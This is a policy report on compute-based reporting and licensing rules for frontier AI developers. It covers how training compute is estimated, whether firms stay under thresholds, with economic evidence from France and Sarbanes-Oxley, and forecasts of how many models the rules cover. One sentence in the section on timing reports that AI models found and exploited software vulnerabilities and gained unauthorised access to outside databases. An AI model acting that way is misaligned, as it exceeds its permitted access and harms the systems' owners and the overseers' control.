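# Unintended effects of compute reporting and licensing rules on AI developers and users

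## What do compute reporting and licensing rules require, and whom do they cover?

Since 2023, a handful of governments have written rules for developers of the most capable AI models. Most of these rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers must report certain information about these models to a regulator or the public, and a few rules and proposals also require them to get official permission. By December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and California had reporting rules in force, New York and Illinois had passed theirs, and the US federal government had tried one and dropped it.

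Compute reporting and licensing rules are meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic accidents and misuse, or at least to give governments warning of it. They may also lead a developer to train a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold, or to keep a product out of a country to avoid its paperwork. Readers need to know what the rules require and whom they cover to judge whether such effects occur and how much the rules contribute to them.

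### Training compute and how to estimate it

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which here means one addition or multiplication. FLOPs measure the amount of computation rather than its speed, so a slow cluster of chips running for a year can reach the same count as a fast one running for a month.

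Engineers use a simple estimate for the usual kind of language model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two come from the forward pass, when the model processes the token and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which adds the other four.

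Take Llama 3.1 405B, which the technology company Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, and California sets its at 10^26. Meta's model used nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of California's, so the EU treats it as high-risk while California gives it no special status. A model of this size crosses the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and would need about 41 trillion to reach California's.

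The estimate is rough. It leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. For the many newer models that send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, N should count only the parameters in use. The estimate also covers only one training run, whereas the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds the compute of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Two competent engineers could therefore reach somewhat different totals for the same model, which could matter a good deal if the model is near a threshold.

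Compute is a convenient measure for legislators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. California relies on this by defining a frontier developer to include anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. But compute is only a proxy for the dangerous capabilities that lawmakers worry about. Third Way notes that the EU accounts for this by letting the European Commission designate a model below its compute threshold as systemically risky based on the model's capabilities.

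### Reporting rules and licensing rules

A reporting rule requires a developer to tell a regulator or the public about a model, its risks or its incidents, but the developer doesn't need anyone's consent to proceed. It can release the model the same day it files the report; California, for example, accepts a report that appears "concurrently with" the release. A licensing rule requires the developer to get official permission before training, releasing or exporting a model, so the developer has to wait for a decision, however long that takes.

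Some rules fall between reporting and licensing. The EU does not require permission to release a general-purpose model, but the Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. In the United States, a pending federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would also let an official intervene. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an "emergency order" suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers under such laws can act without permission but know that an official may stop them. The effect on their behaviour is probably closer to that of reporting in ordinary times and closer to that of licensing in a crisis.

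Almost every compute-based rule so far is a reporting rule, though the federal government required a licence for one already released model in June 2026.

### The main regimes

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data | Report training activity, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
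| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a transparency report; report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
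| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; heavier duties for large developers | Close to California's, with a state oversight office | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Scope shared with California and New York | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed July 2026, audits begin in 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, together with further criteria | Assess and reduce risks over the model's life; report the results to the science ministry | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
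| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Result on a classified test of cyber capability | None that bind; developers may give the government early access | Voluntary scheme |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came first. Its lower threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, which a model with 10 billion parameters reaches after training on fewer than two trillion tokens. The order lasted under fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) recounts. That left little time to observe its effects, since planning and training a large model can take up much of that period.

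California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sorts developers into two tiers, a structure other states have copied. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small frontier developer therefore counts as large if it is controlled by a company with revenue above that threshold. The law does not cover companies without a model above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue.

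Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. Developers in the smaller tier need only give their website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

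Most of the duties fall on large developers. Each must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

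Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover biased hiring tools or ordinary fraud by a person using a chatbot.

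Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, with amendments to the text the legislature had passed. According to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the amendments brought it closer to the Californian law. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the same two tiers in both laws: a transparency report from all frontier developers and a yearly published framework from the large ones. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting an incident, 72 hours.

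Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, points out that no other American jurisdiction requires this. Dunne reads the three state laws as deliberately coordinated, with shared scope and definitions, and argues that together they pull American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's. If three large states impose nearly the same duties on the same few firms, side effects are hard to measure because there is no group of American frontier developers not covered by the laws to compare them with.

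The penalties vary far more than the duties. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000. For a firm that only just counts as large in California, one maximum fine there equals 0.2% of a year's revenue. Based on fines alone, one would expect developers to change their plans in response to the EU's rules and give little attention to California's and South Korea's. But a published finding that a company broke its own safety rules could alarm customers and investors, and so do the company more harm than the fine.

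### The federal position in the United States

No federal statute imposes reporting or licensing duties specifically on frontier developers. Federal action consists of voluntary schemes, bills and attempts to weaken the state laws.

The executive order of June 2, 2026 is the most developed of the voluntary schemes. It selects models by their score on a classified test of cyber capabilities, not by compute. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency maintain the test and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes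 that the order expressly rules out reading the section on this process as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Voluntary schemes can still change behaviour, particularly where the government is also a customer, but such changes are harder to attribute to a rule.

On September 29, six technology companies signed the administration's one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order puts no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), but it began work on a new statutory definition that could change what existing laws cover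 if Congress adopted it.

The FRONTIER Act, one of several bills before Congress, would require developers training models above 10^26 operations to report incidents and undergo independent audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding new duties in those areas, but that provision is now in doubt. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan published an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Trahan's more demanding version has better prospects than it had in the summer,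 though a Republican president would still have to sign it.

Other bills go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Some federal efforts go in the opposite direction and try to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. No attempt since then has become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). For now, developers have to plan for state duties that Congress might replace, strengthen or leave alone, and that uncertainty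 may influence their decisions as much as the duties do.

### Aims, and what counts as a secondary effect

To identify the unintended effects of California's SB 53, we need to know what legislators intended, which they set out in the statute's opening findings. They wanted the government and the public to get timely and accurate information about the most advanced models, and they wanted serious incidents reported promptly. They also wrote that greater transparency can advance competition and that legislation should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules.

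The other regimes have wider or different purposes. The EU AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while keeping a single European market for AI. South Korea's law aims to protect citizens and support national competitiveness. The June 2026 order is mainly about cybersecurity.

A secondary effect is a change that a rule causes but that is not among its stated aims, whether the change is good or bad, foreseen or not. Whether a change counts as secondary therefore depends on the law. If developers began to train fewer very large models, that would be a secondary effect under SB 53, because its findings do not call for less training, but it would be a stated aim of the Sanders and Casar bill. If SB 53 drove small developers out of the market, that would be a secondary effect and also a failure by the law's own standard, given the commitments to smaller companies in its findings.

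The effects of these rules are hard to identify because what happened may differ little from what would have happened without them. California acknowledged in its own findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the most ambitious state bills failed and that the ones that became law mirrored what industry was already doing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, regards mandated transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If the laws do mirror existing practice, their effects, both wanted and unwanted, should be small for firms that already complied and larger for a latecomer with no framework of its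 own.

Timing also makes the comparison harder. Ziosi recounts that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer that delayed a release in 2026 might have done so because of a legal duty or, just as plausibly, because it was alarmed by its own model.

Compute rules can plausibly change decisions such as how much to train a model. A developer whose planned training run would end slightly above a threshold has a reason to end it slightly below, and a stronger reason if crossing the threshold brings many duties at once.

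A developer's duties also depend on what it releases and where. California requires a public report when a developer makes a model available to third parties for use, which does not include sharing it mainly for evaluation. A model kept inside the company therefore needs no public report, although a large developer's confidential summaries to the state must still cover risks from internal use. The European duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer can avoid them by staying out of that market.

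These rules also affect what developers put in writing. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers might respond by insisting that its statements be accurate, or by making its promises vaguer. The law lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years and describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the protected information.

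Reporting rules barely affect whom a company can serve, since they apply regardless of who its customers are. Under licensing and export rules, however, permission can depend on who will get access. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule about Chinese AI developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A company that rents out computing power can hardly comply with such a rule without finding out who its customers are.

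## Do developers keep models below a threshold to avoid the rules?

A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could stay below the EU's threshold by stopping nine-tenths of the way through. Some critics expect developers to do this. The Brookings explainer *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stay just below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) predicts that developers will limit training compute where they can and improve their models in other ways. Neither source offers data, and Cohere has a stake in these rules because it builds language models. Economists have found similar behaviour among firms under older regulations, but the evidence for AI developers is much weaker.

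### The notch argument

Most of the cost of training rises smoothly with the size of the run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that the computing costs very roughly $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. Legal duties instead jump at a threshold, and economists call such a jump a notch. A run of 1.01 × 10^25 operations costs barely more to compute than one of 0.99 × 10^25, but only the larger one brings the EU's extra duties.

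Suppose the duties cost $10 million, counting staff, lawyers, outside testers and any delay. (The figures here are invented.) One firm would gain $8 million by training its model at the planned size instead of stopping at the line, after paying for the extra computing. If it crosses, it ends up $2 million worse off, so it stays below. Another firm would gain $500 million. It pays the $10 million, keeps $490 million and crosses without much thought. The duties would have to cost fifty times as much before this second firm had any reason to hesitate. In general, a firm stays below when

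V(planned size) − V(threshold) < K

where V is what a model of a given size is worth to the firm, net of training costs, and K is the cost of the duties.

The loss from cutting a training run to the threshold is small for firms near the line and grows quickly with distance from it. A firm chooses the size at which more compute would no longer pay for itself, so the last operations in its plan are worth little more than they cost, and it loses almost nothing by dropping them. Each further cut removes more valuable operations. If a 10% cut costs a firm $1 million and the loss grows with the square of the cut, a common approximation for small changes, then a 20% cut costs $4 million and a 30% cut $9 million. If the duties above the threshold cost $10 million, the firm would accept a cut of up to about 32%, so it would stay at 10^25 operations if it had planned a run of up to about 1.46 × 10^25.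 A firm planning 5 × 10^25 would have to cut its run by 80%, which would cost $64 million by the same formula and probably a good deal more, since the approximation gets worse as the cuts get bigger.

Leading developers seem unlikely to keep their models below a threshold to avoid the rules. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. A developer keeping up with that trend would go from 10^25 to 1.46 × 10^25 in a little over three months, so it would be near the threshold only briefly. Avoidance is more likely among firms some way behind, whose largest planned model falls just over the threshold and isn't very valuable to them.

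The cost of crossing a compute threshold also depends on the law and on what the firm has done before. A company that already has a model above the threshold has written its safety procedures and hired its evaluators, so it saves less by keeping the next model below. In California, a developer with revenue under $500 million that crosses 10^26 has to do little more than publish a short transparency report and report incidents. Small firms therefore have little reason to stay below, and the large firms that face the full set of duties usually have too much to gain from a bigger model. Duties also jump at the revenue threshold, which the newsletter post *More on SB 53* likens to a French threshold at 50 employees. The EU applies broadly the same duties at any revenue, and its compute threshold is ten times lower, so 10^25 seems a better place to look for avoidance.

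### Getting capability without pre-training compute

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A developer that wants to do less pre-training can legitimately use other methods instead. In distillation, it trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which teaches the small model more per token than ordinary text would. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters towards the attempts that score well. The developer can also use more computation when the finished model is running, by letting it reason at length or try a question several times before answering. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

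Developers have a strong reason to use some of these methods even where no law applies, because small models are cheaper to run. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 8 × 10^11 operations for each token, and one with 70 billion needs 1.4 × 10^11. Over 10 trillion tokens, using the smaller model saves 6.6 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the EU's threshold. A developer that distils a large model into a small one may therefore just be trying to cut its computing bill. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also cost money, but a developer will choose them whenever they improve the model more per dollar than further pre-training does.

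The substitutes are also less useful for avoiding the rules than they first appear, because the laws count some of them towards a model's total compute. Heim and Koessler quote Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in that total. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither total includes computation at the time of use, so developers trying to avoid the thresholds would probably favour longer reasoning over more reinforcement learning. A move towards both looks more like a response to cost.

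Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to circumvent because, with a given design and training method, less compute means a less capable and therefore less risky model. On this view, a firm that shrinks a model to escape the duties also reduces its risk, which limits the harm from avoidance. Cohere points out that small models often outperform much larger ones, citing Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. But Llama 3 was also newer, so the comparison mostly shows that methods improve over time, which can make a fixed threshold outdated. It doesn't show that a developer can replace compute with something else at a given time without losing anything. If the substitutes had no drawbacks, developers would already be using them to the full. A threshold probably leads a firm near the line to use them somewhat more than it otherwise would, which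 raises its costs or lowers the model's quality.

As one example of avoidance, Cohere expected developers to use less biological-sequence data to escape the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order. Officials worried about biological weapons might have welcomed that change.

Developers might also divide training runs or under-report them, which would be evasion of the rules and not a change in what they build.

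### French firms with 49 employees

To detect avoidance, researchers must estimate what firms would have done without the rule. The bunching method does this using firms far enough from the threshold to be unaffected. It counts the firms at each size, fits a smooth curve to the counts while leaving out sizes near the threshold, and extends the curve across the sizes left out. If firms are avoiding the threshold, there will be more of them just below it than the curve predicts and fewer just above. The size of the surplus and the width of the gap above the threshold indicate how much firms would pay to escape the rule.

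The best-known application comes from France, where Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the laws that begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Such a firm must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and send the administration monthly details of its labour contracts, among other things. In a simplified form of their model, a firm's profit is

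a × f(n) − w × n, with 49 employees or fewer

a × f(n) − t × w × n − F, with 50 or more

Here n is the number of employees, w the wage, f(n) the output of n employees under an average manager and a the manager's ability. F is a fixed cost of the regulations, and t is a multiplier that raises the cost of each employee. At a certain level of ability, a manager earns the same by stopping at 49 employees as by growing to the most profitable size above the threshold and bearing the regulatory costs. Slightly less able managers stop at 49. More able ones grow past 50, to a size that makes the added costs worthwhile. The model therefore predicts a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and no firms in a range of sizes just above that.

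The economists used tax records for 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year, and took their main estimates from manufacturing firms in 2000. Without regulation, firm sizes tend to follow a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so departures from it are easy to see. The economists found an excess of firms starting at around 46 employees and a shortage from 50 to about 59. Firms also stayed at 49 employees longer than at nearby sizes. Of those with exactly 49, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Firms just below 50 employees were more productive than the general trend predicted, as expected if some productive firms were limiting their growth.

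Garicano and colleagues estimated that the regulations cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Hiring the fiftieth employee raised costs by about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, which is surprisingly small given the size of the bulge of firms just below the threshold, though the cost grew with every further hire. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly returns fall as a firm grows, and the implied tax ranges from 0.7% to 5.9%. A researcher can therefore be fairly sure that a bulge exists but still be unsure how large the costs are.

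Researchers also disagree about how much of the bulge comes from false reporting. The tax records show the number of employees each firm declares. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, instead counted employees from social security records, which are much harder for employers to manipulate, and the peak at 49 disappeared. They conclude that many firms grew past the threshold but declared a smaller number. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reporting could explain much, partly because employers who lie risk heavy fines and even prison. Askenazy and colleagues reply that firms in practice face no substantial penalty for declaring too few employees, and they show that firms tended to set up works councils and profit-sharing schemes according to their declared size rather than their real size.

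The evidence doesn't rule out that some firms stayed small because of the rules, but it suggests that much of the bulge reflected what firms reported rather than their actual size. The same problem would affect AI. If regulators find a cluster of models reported at just under 10^25 operations, they won't be able to tell from the reports alone whether developers trained smaller models or underreported their compute.

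### American firms that stayed small

Evidence from American securities law is less exposed to this problem, because the law's measure of company size depends on market prices. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal financial controls and an outside auditor to report on their assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million.

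Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared these companies with others worth less than $150 million that had already crossed the line. Companies in the second group could not regain the exemption just by falling back under $75 million. For most of the period, they could regain it only if both their revenue and their float stayed below $25 million for two years. The researchers then measured how much the difference between the groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the law existed. This removes any lasting difference between the two kinds of company. The study used 6,946 observations, each covering one company in one year.

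Once the rule was in place, the exempt companies' chance of being below $75 million a year later rose by 8.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The companies closest to the threshold did the most to stay below it. Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3% of their total assets relative to smaller exempt companies, which invested no differently from the comparison group. Companies closer to the threshold were also more likely to pay cash out to shareholders, which holds down a company's market value. Exempt companies also seem to have released more bad news in the quarter before their float was officially measured, although that finding rests on only 175 observations.

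Exempt companies with a float under $45 million also responded, though mostly less strongly. Relative to the comparison group, they became 1.9 percentage points more likely to pay out cash, and exempt companies nearer the line were a further 3.2 points more likely. The smaller companies also became 2.2 points less likely to buy other companies, which the investment figure leaves out, but that result is only marginally significant. Under the notch argument, the response should weaken with distance from the line. It did, though it extended to smaller companies than the simple version suggests. The rule on leaving probably strengthened the incentive, since a company that crossed the line once was stuck with the rules. California's law may work similarly, because a developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations keeps its status even if its next model is smaller.

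Companies could stay below the line and still grow. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*, a later study of the same rule, found that exempt companies turned to forms of finance that don't add to the float. Relative to comparison companies, they became 1.8 percentage points more likely to use operating leases (the usual rate was 12.0%) and 4.3 points more likely to issue preferred stock (usually 4.4%). These let a company keep investing while its measured size stayed down, much as reinforcement learning or longer reasoning might let a developer keep improving a model.

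### Nvidia's chips for China

The closest case in computing involves chips rather than models. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exporting advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that reached two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second but was otherwise nearly identical. It later made the H800, a similar variant of its newer H100.

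A year later, the department dropped the data-exchange limit and tightened the limits on processing performance, which then covered both chips. Nvidia again redesigned its products to stay under the limits. Its RTX 4090 graphics card scored about 5,285 on the new measure, over a limit of 4,800, so it made a version for China that scored about 4,707. Its H20 chip scored 2,368, just under a lower limit of 2,400 that applied to some chips. The new limits did not cover memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

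Nvidia said openly that it had designed the chips to comply, and no ordinary commercial reason explains two products that each fall within 2% of a legal limit, so there is little doubt about the motive. But Nvidia had far more at stake than a developer near a compute threshold. Above the limit, it risked losing most of its sales of advanced chips in one of its largest markets, whereas a developer that crosses a compute threshold has to file reports and can go on selling. The case shows that a technology company will design to a numerical limit when enough money depends on it, but it is weak evidence about whether a developer would do so to save a few million dollars in compliance costs.

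### What public data on models can show

No study appears to have tested for bunching in training compute at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The obvious source of data is Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models and estimates the compute used to train each one. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25. The EU had adopted its threshold a year earlier, so the prospect of the duties didn't keep the largest developers below it. The notch argument implies this for firms far above the threshold, but the count doesn't show how firms close to it responded.

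For those firms, the database is probably too small and too imprecise. Suppose it held 40 models for every tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Chance would then put about two models between 0.9 × 10^25 and 10^25. Finding five would hint at avoidance, but chance would produce five or more about 4% of the time. The French economists had data on around 200,000 manufacturing firms.

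Many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training sets, so Epoch has to infer compute from hardware, prices or performance. Its estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Garicano and colleagues showed that if firms' recorded sizes were typically off by about 65%, the bulge at 49 employees would be almost impossible to see. Errors in compute estimates would likewise spread a cluster of models at 0.95 × 10^25 across both sides of the threshold.

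Even when a model clearly used less compute than expected, the reason may have nothing to do with the law. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Epoch says GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had used far more than the one before. The timing could be mistaken for evidence that OpenAI was avoiding the rules.

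Commercial motives explain the fall in training compute much better than legal ones. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found it could get more from reinforcement learning and other later training on a smaller model than from another very large round of pre-training, and it was under pressure to release something soon. The prices fit this explanation, since OpenAI initially charged outside developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was probably still above the 10^25 threshold, so using less compute would not have exempted it from the European rules. No law with a 10^26 threshold was in force in the United States that August, since President Trump had revoked the federal order and California had not yet enacted SB 53. Epoch also expected the fall to be temporary, whereas a developer avoiding a permanent threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

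A proper test would need developers' own compute figures, including those for models below the threshold. Reporting rules mostly don't supply the figures for these smaller models, because a developer whose model stays under the threshold has nothing to report. The EU can get them more easily than the American states can, because it requires most providers of general-purpose models to record their training compute and show the records to the Commission on request. Given the French dispute, the test would also need a second source that the developer doesn't control. Heim and Koessler note that companies renting out computing power can verify how much a customer has used without seeing the model, so their records could serve as that source, as social security records did in France.

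The researcher would then have to rule out other causes. Both thresholds are round numbers, and engineers who set compute budgets in round numbers might produce a cluster near 10^25 even without the AI Act. It would help to compare the years before and after the EU adopted its threshold, and to check whether models also cluster at round numbers with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25. If developers with no European customers also cluster near 10^25, the cause is probably something other than the EU threshold, which gives them no reason to stop there. The French finding on productivity suggests that if developers are avoiding a threshold, models just below it should be unusually capable for their training compute, because their developers would have made up the difference in other ways.

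With so few models, internal documents may be more useful than statistics. A planning memo that compared training runs above and below the threshold, and cited the legal duties as the reason for choosing the smaller one, would show that at least one developer had stayed below the threshold to avoid the rules. No such memo appears to have become public.

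## Does a fixed compute threshold keep covering the right models?

Even if no developer tries to avoid the rules, a fixed compute threshold covers a different set of models each year. Training budgets grow and chips get cheaper, so more models pass the threshold, including some from firms that lawmakers did not set out to regulate. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so models below the threshold begin to have capabilities that once required a training run above it. A regulator can therefore have too many models to supervise and still miss some that it should be supervising.

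### Why the number of covered models grows

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations, which they priced at about $7 million in 2024, would cost half as much in 2026 and under $2 million by late 2028.

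As a hypothetical example, suppose that each year developers release 15 models using at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and another 15 in each tenfold range below that. If the largest run uses 10^26 operations in the first year, a threshold of 10^25 covers 15 models. If the largest run then grows fivefold a year, the same threshold covers about 25 new models in the second year, 36 in the third and 46 in the fourth, or around 120 over the four years. A threshold that stayed at a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover 15 every year.

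In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many new models will exceed various compute thresholds each year. They estimated the total computing power that will be available for AI and the share that will go to training, then divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They expect the number of new models above any fixed threshold to rise every year. If the threshold instead moves with the largest training run to date, staying at a tenth of its compute, their median forecast is steady at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

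Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training, then assumes the other models will be distributed below it in the same proportions as in the past. In its median projection, well over 200 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 models in 2030 are within a factor of ten of the largest run.

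| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's forecast, start of 2027 | – | about 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast, end of 2028 (90% interval) | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI's forecast, 2030 | – | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. That database misses many obscure models, so Kumar and Manning regard their median projections as a lower bound.

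The count in the table is the latest available, but its newest entries date from mid-2025, too early to test the forecasts. It does suggest that the low end of the forecast for 10^25 is easy to reach. Developers released 33 models over that threshold in a little over two years, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 15 a year. After mid-2025, they would need to average only 20 a year to reach 103 by the end of 2028, but 78 a year to reach 306. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are under 10^25 but can't confidently rule out.

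There is less evidence for the 10^26 threshold. The two models in the count are xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, brings the total to three. Epoch AI had forecast about ten by 2026, but the shortfall may not be real, since Epoch has no numerical estimate for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch also says its "speculative" estimates may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

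Twelve developers have models on the list for the 10^25 threshold. Most are large American companies, but the list also includes the oil company Saudi Aramco, with a model that used about half as much compute as GPT-4, and the French start-up Mistral, with two models.

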